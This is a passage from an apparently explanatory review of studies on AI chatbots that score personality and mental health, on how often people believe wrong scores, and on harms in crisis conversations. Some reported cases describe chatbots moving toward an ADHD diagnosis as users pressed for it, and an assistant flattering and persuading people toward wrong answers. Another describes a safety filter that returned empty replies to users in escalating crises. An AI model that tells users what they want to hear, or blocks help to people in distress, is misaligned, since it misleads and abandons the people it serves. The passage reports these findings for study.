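where *r* is the correlation. The next table applies this formula and then imagines an employer who labels the top fifth of AI scores "highly neurotic". The last column gives the share of labelled people whose questionnaire scores are also in the top fifth.

| Correlation | Reduction in typical error | Share of labels that are right |
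|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 20% |
| 0.25 | 3% | 31% |
| 0.38 | 8% | 37% |
| 0.58 | 19% | 48% |
| 0.90 | 56% | 75% |

Even at 0.58, the best result in the 33-person study, just over half the labels would be wrong. A moderate correlation can still be useful in research. For example, researchers can compare the average extraversion of two large groups even if individual scores are noisy, as long as the system doesn't err differently in the two groups, because random errors mostly cancel out.

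### Autism and ADHD

For autism, clinicians have a respected outside reference, the Autism Diagnostic Observation Schedule (ADOS-2), in which a trained examiner leads a person through set activities and scores their behaviour. In *Do Clinician-Scored Examples Help LLMs Code ADOS-2 from Hour-Long Transcripts?*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether Qwen3.8-27B could reproduce clinicians' scores on eight speech-related items. They used transcripts of hour-long sessions with Chinese-speaking children, 40 of whom were in the test group.

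Agreement between the model and the clinician was poor. Weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses, was 0.30 when the model read the full transcript and between 0.22 and 0.30 for most of the other methods. With the full transcript, the model gave exactly the clinician's score 45% of the time. Always choosing each item's most common score would have been right about 53% of the time among all 48 children in the study. The model did better on unusual interests (0.57) and rapport (0.51) than on how the child responded socially (0.08).

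Lin and colleagues also gave the model examples that clinicians had scored, then replaced every score with a wrong one. About a third of its predictions changed, but agreement with the clinicians fell only from 0.25 to 0.23, so the examples influenced the model without teaching it the clinicians' scale. In a later exploratory analysis, a statistical correction raised agreement to 0.46, which suggests that the model could rank the children better than it could score them. The transcripts were unusually difficult because they came from speech recognition software and didn't mark who was speaking.

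Hu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploiting large language models for diagnosing autism associated language disorders*, used GPT models to find repetitive or idiosyncratic speech in ADOS-2 interviews. The title suggests more than the study's design can show, because all 35 participants already had an autism diagnosis. The test could show whether a model recognises a way of speaking among autistic people, but not whether it can tell autistic people from anyone else. One of the features the researchers listed was overly formal language, which some non-autistic people also use, including people speaking a second language.

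Video can show gestures and expressions that a transcript leaves out. *Multimodal LLM vs. Human-Measured Features for AI Predictions of Autism* describes a test in which Gemini models rated behaviour in home videos and separate classifiers used the ratings to predict autism. Accuracy rose from 72.0% with Gemini 1.5 Flash to 89.6% with Gemini 2.5 Pro, close to the 92% to 98% that carefully selected human raters achieve. The models did best when the signs of autism were clear, but families most need help with ambiguous cases.

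*Large Language Models as Simulative Agents for Neurodivergent Adult Psychometric Profiles* (2026) describes models that read interviews with adults and then filled in questionnaires about ADHD and autistic traits on their behalf. The researchers report that the answers followed what people had said, without the general overestimation the researchers had feared. However, on the part of an autism questionnaire about attention to detail, the errors were nearly as large as those of random answers. The researchers also warn that the method may disadvantage people who give short or less articulate answers. Qin, Bai and colleagues found that an ADHD label can also depend on how the person asks, as general chatbots moved towards the diagnosis when users became more convinced of it.

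### Psychosis risk, addiction and sexual orientation

Psychosis is among the most stigmatised labels. *Evaluating large language models for assessment of psychosis risk* tested 11 models on parts of specialist interviews with 373 people, 78% of whom researchers had classed as at high risk. Llama 3.3 70B found 93% of the high-risk cases but also wrongly flagged 42% of the other people (a specificity of 58%). Most errors came from treating ordinary experiences as signs of illness. In a group of 1,000 people with 50 at high risk, those rates would produce about 47 correct flags and 399 false ones.

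Some characteristics leave traces in a person's writing even when the person doesn't mention them. In *Hidden Signals in Language*, Agarwalla and Sayer (2026) trained simple classifiers on Reddit comments, and the classifiers often identified the writer's gender, country or personality type better than a naive guess would. That accuracy is enough to raise a privacy concern, but far too low to justify labelling an individual.

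In *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026), a model inferred an average of nine personal attributes from each of 240 synthetic conversations. Sexual orientation was among the attributes tested. For mental health attributes, the correct answer was among the model's three guesses 95.3% of the time, although the first guess was less reliable. The speakers were invented and had no traits beyond those in the script, so the results can't show how often a model would be right about a real person who has chosen not to mention their orientation.

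Mass General Brigham describes a 2025 study of stigmatising language in what models write about alcohol and drug use. This is a different problem from misjudging a person's substance use, because a model could use respectful language and still be unable to tell heavy drinking from addiction.

### When stigma distorts the reference

People have good reasons to hide a characteristic that others may hold against them. When AI systems are judged against what people report about themselves, this can make a poor system look better than a good one. Imagine 1,000 people, 50 of whom have been addicted to alcohol. On a questionnaire, 30 of the 50 admit it and 20 deny it. One AI system detects all 50 from conversation. A cruder system flags only those who openly mention their addiction, the same 30 who admitted it on the questionnaire.

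| | People flagged | Flags that match the questionnaire | Apparent share of flags that are right | True share of cases found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect system | 50 | 30 | 60% | 100% |
| Cruder system | 30 | 30 | 100% | 60% |

Researchers who used the questionnaire as their reference would choose the cruder system. Medical records would help with addiction, but they mostly cover people who sought treatment, and shame keeps some people from seeking it.

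There is no equivalent of a medical record for checking someone's sexual orientation. Attraction, behaviour and the word a person uses for themselves don't always match, and nobody else is in a better position to say which one counts. If a model contradicts someone's account of their own orientation, no further test can establish that the model is right. Personality is a little easier to check because friends or colleagues can also rate a person, but their opinions can't establish the truth either.

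People may also under-report their own prejudices because they know others find them unacceptable. Meng and colleagues tried to reduce this problem by asking about everyday situations. Their reference labels still came from annotators' readings of what people chose to write, and they did not observe how anyone treated a real person with depression.

### Stigma in the models

A model that judges people may be biased against them in the same ways as the public. *Disclosure is not destigmatization* points out that people may find it easy to confide in a chatbot that still reinforces harmful assumptions about them.

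*Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses prevents LLMs from safely replacing mental health providers* (Moore, Grabb and colleagues, 2025) tested five models on short descriptions of people with depression, schizophrenia, alcohol dependence or ordinary troubles. The models answered questions from a long-running American survey, such as whether they would work closely with the person or expected the person to be violent. The November 2024 version of GPT-4o gave stigmatising answers 38% of the time, and Llama 3.1 405B did so 75% of the time. For alcohol dependence, the figures were 43% and 79%. None of the models showed stigma towards people with ordinary troubles. Throughout, the prompt told the models to follow good therapeutic practice, including not stigmatising clients.

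The percentages depend heavily on the questions. Every model always refused to let the person with alcohol dependence marry into the family, but a model has no family, and its answer may just imitate what people tend to say. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that survey answers may not predict what a model does elsewhere. They also didn't have the models score real patients, so the results don't show whether models that give more stigmatising answers would score people with alcohol dependence less accurately.

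Later research used less direct questions. SafetyNews' *AI Chatbots play growing role from hiring to health care* (2026) describes a study in *Nature Health* by Xi Wang of Peking University and colleagues, who tested models including Claude, ChatGPT and DeepSeek. When asked about openly prejudiced statements, the models generally gave less stigmatising answers than people had in earlier surveys. The researchers then asked the models to complete 51 short stories. In one, Nick applies for a room in a shared flat and mentions his health, and the model writes what the flatmates decide. The models were 13 to 17 times more likely to write a negative ending for a character with a health condition than for a healthy one. The 399 people who completed the same stories were up to 23 times more likely to do so.

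Ratios that large can arise when healthy characters almost never get a bad ending. The stories are also ambiguous in the same way as the participants' remarks about Avery's neighbours, because a model that has the flatmates reject Nick may be predicting prejudice without endorsing it. But the distinction may matter little to someone using an AI system to choose tenants if the prediction influences the recommendation.

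### Newer models and their reasoning

In *Analyzing LLM Reasoning to Uncover Mental Health Stigma*, Sankar, Nafar and colleagues (2026) repeated Moore and colleagues' test with eight models, including Claude Opus 4.5 from late 2025, and added four conditions. They also examined the reasoning the models wrote before answering. The researchers work for BetterHelp, an online therapy company.

The more capable Claude models gave less stigmatising final answers, but their reasoning did not improve in the same way. Many models reached an acceptable answer for a troubling reason. One was willing to let a woman with depression marry into the family because her illness was treatable, which implies that a lasting illness would be a reason to reject her. Telling a model to act as a therapist usually made its final answers less stigmatising but its reasoning more so, partly because it began to treat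 everyday difficulties as symptoms. In 42 responses about a person with ordinary troubles, Claude Opus 4.5's reasoning received 18 stigma tags, compared with 40 to 58 for other models. Giving a screening chatbot a therapist's role could therefore make it more likely to find illness in healthy people.

The tag counts warrant some caution because Claude Opus 4.5 assigned the tags, including those on its own reasoning. Two clinicians largely agreed with its tags on 100 examples, but they could see the tags while judging. The definition of stigma is also very broad. The researchers wrote one description to portray an eating disorder, then counted a model's remark that the person "shows signs of an eating disorder" as moderate stigma because it didn't account for the wellness culture around the person. A screening tool should notice such signs, so a model could lower its stigma count by becoming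 worse at screening.

More recent models still differ from one another. *Toward safer digital sexual health communication* tested three models on 30 questions about sexually transmitted infections. GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.6 gave the most accurate answers, but GPT-5.4 used less destigmatising language than Kimi K2.6 or DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

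## Who is most likely to believe a wrong score?

A wrong score does more damage when the person it describes accepts it. In a small test within the ConvScale study of self-efficacy, Qin and colleagues asked participants to reconsider each item on which the AI's score differed from their own. Participants saw the two scores side by side, along with the transcript, the passages the AI had relied on and its written reason. They then chose a final score and explained their choice. They took the AI's score in 38 of 72 cases (53%), kept their own in 31 (43%) and picked another in 3 (4%).

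A split of 38 to 31 could easily arise by chance. At least six people sided with the AI on one item and against it on another, so the group did not divide neatly into believers and sceptics.

Some participants moved their scores towards the AI's because they thought they had been too modest. Others noticed that the examples they had given in the interview contradicted their questionnaire answers, or said that the AI's explanation had clarified what "exactly true" meant on the scale. Participants most often rejected the AI's score because they thought it was based on too little evidence. One person objected that the AI had relied on a single example of sticking to a goal, when there were many more of not doing so. Another had been thinking about life outside work. A few disagreed with the AI about values, such as whether relying on other people's help counts as solving a problem.

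The study had no independent way to tell which score was right. A participant who went from 2 to 3 may have corrected a score that was too low or been persuaded to accept one that was too high, and the data would look the same either way. The screen also favoured the AI by showing quotations and an argument for its score but not for the participant's. Qin and colleagues could have distinguished correction from persuasion by secretly shifting some of the AI's scores by a point and supplying a matching argument. If participants had accepted the altered scores as often as the real ones, persuasion would be the better explanation.

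Qin and colleagues warn that mistaken AI scores could mislead people, especially those who lack critical thinking and are easily persuaded. They measured neither trait, and for this point they cite only a theoretical article on AI persuasion. The warning is therefore a conjecture, but later experiments on a different kind of advice allow a partial test.

### Advice from an assistant that is always wrong

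Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, asked people 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, and had them say how confident they were in their answers. Participants then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each. In the first three experiments, the participants were psychology students and the adviser was GPT-4.5, which OpenAI has since withdrawn. The researchers told the model which answer to argue for and allowed it to make false statements.

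On the first four questions, the assistant argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the participant. On the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant. Some participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, while others got no feedback. The table gives the share who adopted the assistant's answer to the fifth question.

| Fifth question | Feedback after each conversation | Assistant right four times | Assistant wrong four times |
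|---|---|---|---|
| Participant was unsure | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| Participant was unsure | No | 90% | 89% |
| Participant was confident and correct | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| Participant was confident and correct | No | 38% | 48% |

(When participants were unsure, the assistant argued for the truth about half the time, and Jones and colleagues estimate that some 40% of people would have switched by chance. When participants were confident and correct, the assistant always argued for the wrong answer, and the chance rate was about 3%.)

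Without feedback, the assistant's four earlier wrong answers did not reduce its influence. The gap between 38% and 48% in the last row is small enough to be chance. This lack of effect is worrying for conversational assessments, because people aren't told whether a personality or distress score is correct when they receive it. A clinician may contradict the score weeks later, but many people who use a general chatbot will never get a second opinion.

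Jones and colleagues gave participants in these three experiments a questionnaire on general susceptibility to persuasion. People who scored one standard deviation higher were 3.9 percentage points more likely to adopt the assistant's answer. If an assistant persuaded 50 out of 100 people with average scores, it would persuade about 54 out of 100 with high scores and 46 out of 100 with low scores. This gives some support to the warning about easily persuaded people, but the difference is small.

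The link came mainly from one of the questionnaire's ten parts, need for cognition, which is a person's willingness to think hard. Each additional standard deviation went with 3.9 points less persuasion and a 3.6-point smaller shift in confidence. It was the only part whose link with confidence remained significant after correction for multiple tests, and its link with changed answers fell just short of significance (p = 0.054). Being willing to think hard isn't the same as being good at it, so the result only partly tests the claim about critical thinking.

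Students who rated themselves as more expert in physics, logic or probability were more accurate at the start, but they were no better at resisting the assistant. In probability, those with higher self-ratings were slightly easier to persuade. Only 3% of the ratings were "advanced", however, so the experiments can't show whether real specialists would resist it better.

The participants' circumstances mattered much more than their traits. Feedback reduced the always-wrong assistant's influence by 28 points when people were unsure and by 27 points when they were confident. Across all four experiments, the model persuaded an estimated 82% of people who were 50% confident in a correct answer, compared with 60% of those who were 90% confident. When participants were confident and correct, a conversation changed 42% of their answers, while a one-line hint giving the same wrong answer changed 17%.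 A score with a fluent explanation may therefore be harder to reject than a bare number.

People can doubt a chatbot in general and still accept what it has just told them. Students who had received feedback on the always-wrong assistant rated its reliability at 2.5 out of 7, but 61% of them adopted its last answer.

These results may not carry over fully to scores about a person. Participants earned nothing for correct answers and probably cared little about the questions. They had no private knowledge of physics, whereas people know a good deal about their own sleep, moods and habits. As one ConvScale participant wrote, "Ultimately I know myself better than the AI would". Participants also completed the susceptibility questionnaire after the conversations, and people who had just learned they had been misled may have described themselves as easier to persuade.

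### Invented predictions and a sham mind-reading machine

In *Super-Intelligence or Superstition?*, Lee, Amores and colleagues (2024) had 238 adults complete sham astrology and personality assessments and play an investment game. Each person then received invented predictions about their future investing, supposedly based on AI, astrology and personality psychology. The predictions were positive for half the participants and negative for the other half.

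Many participants found the made-up predictions convincing. Women with a bachelor's degree who received positive predictions, the study's baseline group, gave the AI prediction an estimated validity rating of 5.1 out of 7. They rated the personality prediction about the same and the astrological one 0.66 points lower. Negative predictions were rated 1.19 points lower than positive ones, whatever their source, so the estimated rating of the AI prediction among women with the same education who received negative predictions was about 3.9, roughly neutral.

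Analytic thinking did not protect participants from believing the AI prediction in the study by Lee, Amores and colleagues. The study measured thinking style by combining need for cognition with a short test of whether people stop to check an intuitive but wrong answer. More analytic participants rated the prediction slightly more valid, though the difference could be chance. Self-reported gullibility had no clear effect either, but participants reported it after rating the predictions, when some may have been reluctant to admit to it.

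Need for cognition may have helped in one study and not the other because the tasks differed. Jones and colleagues' assistant gave arguments, and a person willing to work through them could find the flaw, whereas an invented forecast of someone's investing has no argument to work through. If this explanation is right, thoughtful people would have an advantage when an AI score comes with reasons they can check, but little advantage when it is a bare label. The effect in Jones and colleagues' experiments was also small enough that a study of 238 people could miss it.

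Attitudes predicted belief better than thinking style did. A participant whose view of AI was one standard deviation more positive than average rated the AI prediction about a third of a point more valid. Belief in the paranormal had a similar effect. People more interested in investing believed all three predictions more, while conscientious people believed them less.

Lee, Amores and colleagues also report that people who believed the astrological prediction tended to believe the AI one, and they describe trust in AI as a kind of "rational superstition". This correlation is weaker evidence than it seems because each participant received either all good news or all bad news, which would push their three ratings in the same direction. The listed controls for this analysis don't include the type of news.

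In *Emulating Future Neurotechnology Using Magic*, Olson, Cyr and colleagues (2022) used stage magic to convince 59 people that a machine could read their preferences and detect their errors. The machine then gave each person randomly assigned feedback that their brain held a positive or a negative attitude towards charity. About 80% of participants in both groups came up with reasons why the feedback made sense. Their stated attitudes shifted in the direction of the feedback, but their donations did not change.

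The equipment included a fake brain scanner that supposedly used AI to decode brain activity. *People Thought an AI Was Brilliantly Analyzing Their Personalities* quotes the researchers as saying that no participant voiced suspicion at any point. It probably helped that the machine first appeared to get small things right, which gave participants a reason to believe it about something they couldn't check. A chatbot that accurately summarises someone's week before giving a wrong score could be believed for the same reason.

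None of these experiments gave anyone a false depression score, and people might be either more or less likely to believe one. They can compare the score with their sleep, appetite and mood over the past two weeks, which is much better evidence than anyone has about their own hidden attitude toward charity. But almost everyone can recall a few bad nights or a cancelled evening with friends, so a person looking for reasons to accept the score would find some. Researchers could study this more safely by starting with a mild trait such as self-efficacy, altering some scores at random and telling participants the truth before they leave.

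### Why vague descriptions feel accurate

The Barnum effect is the tendency to accept general statements as accurate descriptions of oneself. Lee, Amores and colleagues suggest it as one reason their participants found generic predictions personal. For example, most people who read "You usually cope well, but some weeks are harder than you let others see" can think of such a week, and the memory feels like confirmation. The sentence would fit almost anyone, but it seems specific because the reader has supplied the detail.

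This feeling is a poor test of accuracy. Suppose the sentence fits 90% of people with depression and 90% of people without it. In a group of 1,000 people, 200 of whom have depression, 180 people with depression and 720 without it would agree with the sentence. Of those 900 people, 20% have depression, the same share as in the whole group. Nearly everyone would call the description accurate, but their agreement wouldn't help identify who is depressed.

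Flattery makes people still more receptive. The lower ratings for bad news in the investment study fit this. Jones and colleagues also analyzed the persuasion tactics in their conversations and found that when the assistant flattered a participant in its first message, the odds that the participant eventually agreed were about 2.5 times as high. The researchers did not assign flattery at random, so it may partly have been a response to participants who were already easier to persuade.

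For mental health, this suggests that people may accept a falsely reassuring result more readily than a falsely alarming one. The pattern could reverse for someone who wants a diagnosis. A person who has struggled for years and suspects ADHD may welcome confirmation, and the chatbots that became more certain as users grew more convinced would give such users the answer they hoped for.

A conversational assessment can also feel personal without being vague. ConvScale's explanations quote the person's own words, so the evidence is real even when the conclusion is wrong. The participants who complained about conclusions based on a single example had noticed this problem.

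### Trust in AI screening

HopeBot's users generally trusted the chatbot's PHQ-9 score more than the score from the questionnaire they had filled in alone. *Development and Evaluation of HopeBot* reports that 75 of the 132 participants explained which score they trusted more. Of these, 53 (71%) chose the chatbot's, 14 (19%) chose the questionnaire's, and 8 (11%) trusted both equally. Twenty of the 75 had received identical scores, so at least 33 of the 55 people whose scores differed trusted the chatbot's more.

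Their reasons were mostly about the experience of using HopeBot. They most often said that it gave detailed guidance or examples that clarified their feelings, and the next most common reason was its emotional support. Guidance could well improve an answer, for instance when someone has misunderstood an item, but feeling supported doesn't show whether the score is right. Some of those who preferred the questionnaire said that the chatbot's prompts led them to overthink, while their first answers had been more spontaneous.

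Some people trust AI screening before they have tried it. Lee, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *AI-based early mental health screening for local public officials*, surveyed 126 officials in South Korea's Gyeonggi Province. Only 3.2% had ever used an AI diagnosis, but 73.8% said they trusted AI results more than questionnaires. Their answers therefore mostly reflect their expectations of AI. The officials volunteered from a group of 412 invited by email, and people who distrust AI may have been less likely to reply.

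Worry about stigma may partly explain the appeal of AI screening. More than half the officials thought colleagues would judge them for seeking counselling, and 81.7% agreed that AI screening could reduce stigma. But those who perceived more stigma were not significantly more likely to trust AI results. People may want a private assessment without believing it is more accurate.

Jones and colleagues also found that people's trust in an assistant starts high. In their fourth experiment, which used GPT-5 and adults from the general US population, some participants had an assistant that was right half the time. On the first question, before the assistant had any track record, participants sided with it in 74% of disagreements. People in these experiments lost trust mainly when feedback exposed the assistant's mistakes.

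Direct comparisons of AI and doctor labels are much less conclusive. Shahsavar and Choudhury (2024), in *User Trust in a Depression Screening App*, gave 17 students two identical explanations of their depression score, one labelled as the AI's and one as a doctor's. Eleven chose the AI's, but a split at least that uneven would occur about a third of the time if everyone chose at random. Afterwards the students rated their trust in the AI result at 3.1 out of 4 and in the doctor's at 3.2. The researchers suggest that brain recordings showed deeper trust among those who chose the AI, but the two groups' recordings did not differ significantly.

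Not everyone prefers AI. Participants in Raimi and colleagues' study were less willing to follow recommendations from a screening chatbot than from a human professional. HopeBot's users had volunteered to spend about 25 minutes with a chatbot, and most already used language models regularly, so a clinic that offered the same tool to every patient would probably meet more resistance.

### Changes in self-image

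A chatbot may influence how people see themselves even without giving them a score. In *AI-exhibited Personality Traits Can Shape Human Self-concept through Conversations* (2026), Li, Song and colleagues asked 92 American adults to rate themselves on 20 traits from 0 to 100%, chat with GPT-4o for 5 to 15 minutes, and then rate themselves again. Half discussed personal topics, such as what they would do if time and money were no object, and the other half discussed impersonal ones, such as why cats are popular online. The researchers also had GPT-4o fill in the same trait questionnaire 100 times and averaged its answers.

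They measured the distance between a person and the chatbot by adding up the differences on all 20 traits:

distance = |person's trait 1 − AI's trait 1| + … + |person's trait 20 − AI's trait 20|.

With ratings expressed as fractions, people's distance from the chatbot's ratings can range from 0 to 20. It fell from 4.19 to 3.83 after personal conversations. After impersonal conversations it fell from 4.55 to 4.38, which was not a significant change. Longer conversations were associated with slightly more movement towards the chatbot's ratings. In the personal group, 33 of 46 people said they had noticed no change in how they saw themselves.

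The effect was small. A drop of 0.36 over 20 traits is about 1.8 points per trait on the 100-point scale, compared with about 0.8 points in the impersonal group. Across both groups, people changed their rating of each trait by an average of nearly 8 points between the two occasions, so most of the movement had nothing to do with becoming more like GPT-4o. They gave the second rating straight after the chat, and the researchers describe the change as a short-term shift.

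The change could also come from mood rather than imitation. Talking about hopes and dreams may put people in a good mood and lead them to rate themselves as more cheerful or sociable. If GPT-4o also rated itself highly on those traits, people would appear to move towards it even if its personality had no influence on them. Comparing chatbots with markedly different personalities would help to settle this, because imitation should move people's self-ratings in different directions.

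Even a small change in how people see themselves could complicate tests of the AI's accuracy. In the ConvScale study, half the participants completed the questionnaire after the AI interview. If the interview caused such a change, the questionnaire would not be a fully independent check on the AI's scores, and the two might agree more closely as a result.

### Age, AI literacy, depression and loneliness

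Developers and researchers often describe young people, people who know little about AI, and people in distress as especially vulnerable to a chatbot's mistakes. The evidence differs for each group, and much of it is about trust in AI rather than belief in a wrong score.

In the investment study, whose participants were 19 to 75 years old, younger adults believed the invented predictions more than older adults did. The difference between a 30-year-old and a 60-year-old was roughly half a point out of 7. It was just as large for astrology, so it wasn't specific to AI. Among the Korean officials, trust in AI did not differ significantly by age, but only two of them were in their twenties. None of these studies included anyone under 18, so they don't test the common assumption that teenagers are more susceptible.

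Familiarity with AI made no clear difference in the investment study. But participants rated their own familiarity, and someone can use chatbots every day without understanding how they go wrong. A proper test would measure what people know about AI's errors and then see whether they believe a wrong score. The Korean survey can't answer the question, because only about four of the officials had used AI diagnosis, too few to compare with the rest. For now, a favourable attitude towards AI is a better-supported risk factor than a lack of knowledge about it.

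The evidence on depression is unclear. Trust in HopeBot's result varied significantly with the severity of people's depression (p = 0.02), but it did not rise or fall steadily as severity increased. Only 14 of the 132 participants scored 15 or more on their own questionnaire, so one or two people could have shaped the pattern. The closest evidence on anxiety comes from the investment study, which found that emotional stability, the opposite of neuroticism, had no significant effect on belief. Job stress was also unrelated to trust in AI among the Korean officials. None of these results is a test of people with an anxiety disorder.

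There is even less evidence that loneliness makes people believe wrong scores. A lonely person might value a chatbot's company and be reluctant to contradict it, but none of these studies measured loneliness.

Depression could still indirectly make people more likely to accept a wrong score, whatever their need for cognition, because someone who is depressed may doubt their own judgement. Jones and colleagues found that people were much easier to persuade when they were unsure of their own answer. To test this, researchers would need to ask people how confident they are in their own rating before showing them the AI's, which neither the ConvScale nor the HopeBot study did.

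## What harm can a wrong score do?

A wrong score causes harm mostly through how people respond to it. Someone who scores too high may worry, adopt a label, start a treatment they don't need or face a crisis intervention they don't want. Someone who scores too low may stop looking for help, and a clinic or chatbot may miss a risk of suicide. Researchers have measured only a few of these harms. A few others have appeared in individual cases, and the rest are plausible but hypothetical.

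Diel, Torous and colleagues (2026), in *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*, screened 3,137 articles and kept 119. They found 22 types of harm in the 32 conceptual articles, which most often mentioned threats to privacy (13 articles), invented information (12) and bias (12). Only one article suggested that a chatbot might strengthen a person's identity as a patient, which is the harm closest to adopting a wrong label. These counts reflect what researchers worry about. Diel and colleagues call the conceptual work speculative and say it remains unclear how often these harms occur and how they affect users.

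The review also covers 29 empirical articles on using chatbots for mental health support. Eighteen tested models on written cases or benchmarks, and only two studied patients' conversations with a chatbot. The tests show that chatbots can underestimate or overestimate severe cases, but they can't measure harm because the patients are invented. Real users might follow a bad reply, argue with it or ignore it. Diel and colleagues conclude that nobody has yet quantified the harm or established that inappropriate replies cause it.

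### Worry, labels and unneeded treatment

The best measurements of how a score affects people come from online questionnaires, not AI conversations. In DISCOVER, a German randomised trial that ran from 2021 to 2022, adults filled in the PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire, on a website. *Automated Feedback After Internet-Based Depression Screening* reports that 4,878 people completed it. The trial enrolled the 1,178 who scored 10 or more and had received no depression diagnosis or treatment in the past year. It randomly assigned them to standard feedback, feedback tailored to their symptoms, or no feedback. Both kinds of feedback told people that they had significant depressive symptoms, urged them to see a professional and described the available treatments.

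Interviewers telephoned participants a few days later to check for major depression. *Benefits and harms of internet-based depression screening followed by automated feedback* (Sikorski, 2025) reports that 62% met the criteria. The other 38% or so had a false positive, so the trial can show what happens to people after one.

*Potential Harms of Feedback After Web-Based Depression Screening* (Sikorski, Löwe and colleagues, 2025) compared the three groups on several possible harms. The figures cover the 948 participants who followed the trial's procedures and supplied follow-up data.

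| Outcome | Rates in the three groups |
|---|---|
| New diagnosis of depression or burnout, although the interview had found no major depression | 3.5–4.9% |
| New depression treatment, although the interview had found no major depression | 7.2–8.3% |
| Depression clearly worse after one or six months | 2–6.8% |
| Concern about symptoms clearly worse after one or six months | 0.7–2.9% |
| More frequent suicidal thoughts after six months | 6.8–13.1% |
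| More frequent suicidal thoughts after one month | No feedback 6.4%, tailored 8.1%, standard 12.3% |

Hearing the result made no clear difference to diagnosis, treatment, depression or worry. If 38% of each group were false positives, about one in five of those people started treatment within six months, including in the group that never learned its scores. Without that group for comparison, researchers might have attributed their treatment to the feedback. Some of the treatment may have been appropriate, because a person without major depression can have an anxiety disorder or become depressed after the interview.

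Suicidal thoughts after one month are the exception. They became more frequent in 12.3% of people with standard feedback and 6.4% without feedback, a difference of about one person in 17. An increase meant moving up at least one step on a four-step item, for instance from "not at all" to "several days". This was the only statistically significant result (p = 0.01) among 16 comparisons. If feedback had no effect, 16 independent comparisons would still produce at least one result that strong about 15% of the time. Tailored feedback produced no significant increase, and neither kind did after six months. Sikorski and colleagues treat the increase as a risk they can't rule out, which seems right.

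All three groups answered the same questions, so the trial isolates the effect of hearing the result but can't measure the effect of the questions themselves. Sikorski also describes interviews with 26 participants. Some found the questions alone an emotional burden, while others felt more self-aware or less alone.

A false alarm from a chatbot could do more damage than the DISCOVER trial suggests. Everyone in the trial had reported enough symptoms to reach the cut-off, whereas a chatbot can give a high score to someone with hardly any symptoms and add a fluent explanation. The trial also didn't measure whether people came to see themselves as depressed, so for now that remains a proposed harm.

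### Unwanted crisis interventions

*Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?*, a 2026 review, describes a test in which GPT-4o recommended hospital for every veteran, however mild the case. Across the three chatbots tested, ratings were too low for the most acute cases and too high for the least acute. A service that followed GPT-4o's advice would admit people who were safe at home and fill beds that others needed. These were only recommendations, and it is unknown how often a mistaken AI score has led to a police visit or an involuntary admission.

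A less drastic kind of overreaction is an unnecessary appointment. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) gave 60 vignettes, mostly about physical complaints, to ChatGPT Health, a consumer tool that OpenAI launched in January 2026. They varied each vignette in 16 ways, changing details such as the patient's race or a relative's opinion. When the right advice was to stay at home, ChatGPT Health recommended more care than necessary in 83 of 128 replies (65%). Most of these replies recommended a routine doctor's visit, and none recommended going to an emergency department.

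### False reassurance and delayed care

ChatGPT Health made the opposite mistake with emergencies. In 33 of 64 replies (52%), it told people who needed an emergency department to see a doctor within a day or two. All 64 replies concerned just two conditions, an asthma attack and a complication of diabetes, and 28 of the 33 errors were about asthma. The 52% is therefore weak evidence about emergencies in general and no evidence about psychiatric ones. In another 128 replies about textbook emergencies such as stroke, ChatGPT Health never underestimated the urgency.

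In the asthma case, ChatGPT Health mentioned a sign that the patient's breathing was failing, then discounted it because the patient could still speak in full sentences. In cases where two levels of urgency were reasonable, comments from family or friends who played down the symptoms raised the share of recommendations that changed from 3.3% to 13.3%. People with depression often play down their own symptoms, so a chatbot that assesses them could make a similar mistake.

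No one yet knows whether a falsely low mental health score delays care. Nadkarni, Faust and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Mental Health*, warn that patients may mistake a chatbot's output for professional advice and be unable to judge its accuracy. DISCOVER can't show what happens after a falsely low score, because it enrolled only people who scored 10 or more. Researchers could test whether such scores delay care by telling a random selection of low scorers their result, interviewing all the low scorers for depression, and comparing how soon the depressed people in each group seek help.

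In some documented cases, a person's risk remained hidden from everyone who might have helped. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes a 29-year-old woman who told the chatbot, but not her therapist, parents or best friend, about her suicidal thoughts. She later died. Her parents knew she was anxious and sleeping badly, but thought her job search was the cause. Her case shows that a chatbot can hold information that no clinician has. It doesn't establish that the chatbot misjudged her, or that a different reply would have saved her life. Hudon, who reviewed reports of psychiatric harm from chatbots in 2026, notes that they come largely from journalism rather than verified clinical data.

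### When a chatbot detects the risk but responds badly

Even a correct assessment helps only if something useful follows. *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, October 2026) reported that chatbots are good at spotting distress but frequently fail to refer people to help. A large test published the same month shows that results depend heavily on what counts as a failure.

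In *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026), clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the user's side of 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm, each with a checklist for a good reply. The researchers ran 25 models through every conversation three times, and three AI judges graded the final replies. In 36,337 of these runs, the model met every checklist item for recognising the crisis. In 12,824 of those (35.3%), it missed at least one item on getting the person help, such as naming the right crisis service. The best model missed at least one such item in 15.9% of the crises it recognised.

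About a third of these conversations failed, but most of the failures still included some route to human help. In the 200 failed conversations that Rein and colleagues examined closely, the model offered such a route in 94.5% and named a crisis line or emergency service in 77%. The 5.5% with no route work out at about 2% of all recognised crises. Most of the failures were incomplete or generic advice, which can still matter to someone in danger but is much less serious than offering no help.

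Recognition was also less reliable than the headline suggests. By the same counts, the models missed at least one recognition item in about 32% of the runs that could be graded on both recognition and help. Some of those misses are debatable, because the clinicians disagreed about whether a reply must name the person's distress or can show understanding in other ways.

The median model met 94.5% of the items on avoiding harmful content but only 46% of those on de-escalation. Inability doesn't seem to be the main reason models miss items, since when Rein and colleagues showed models a reply that met an item they had missed, the models could usually tell that it did but still preferred their own. Longer replies also tended to score higher because they have more room to satisfy a checklist, but a person in crisis may not want to read 700 words.

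One model returned an empty reply in 7.5% of conversations. The rate was 34.2% in conversations with a pattern of escalation but only 0.8% in those about planning suicide. A safety filter apparently reacted more to agitation than to danger. Older tests that reward a model for refusing would have counted each empty reply as a success.

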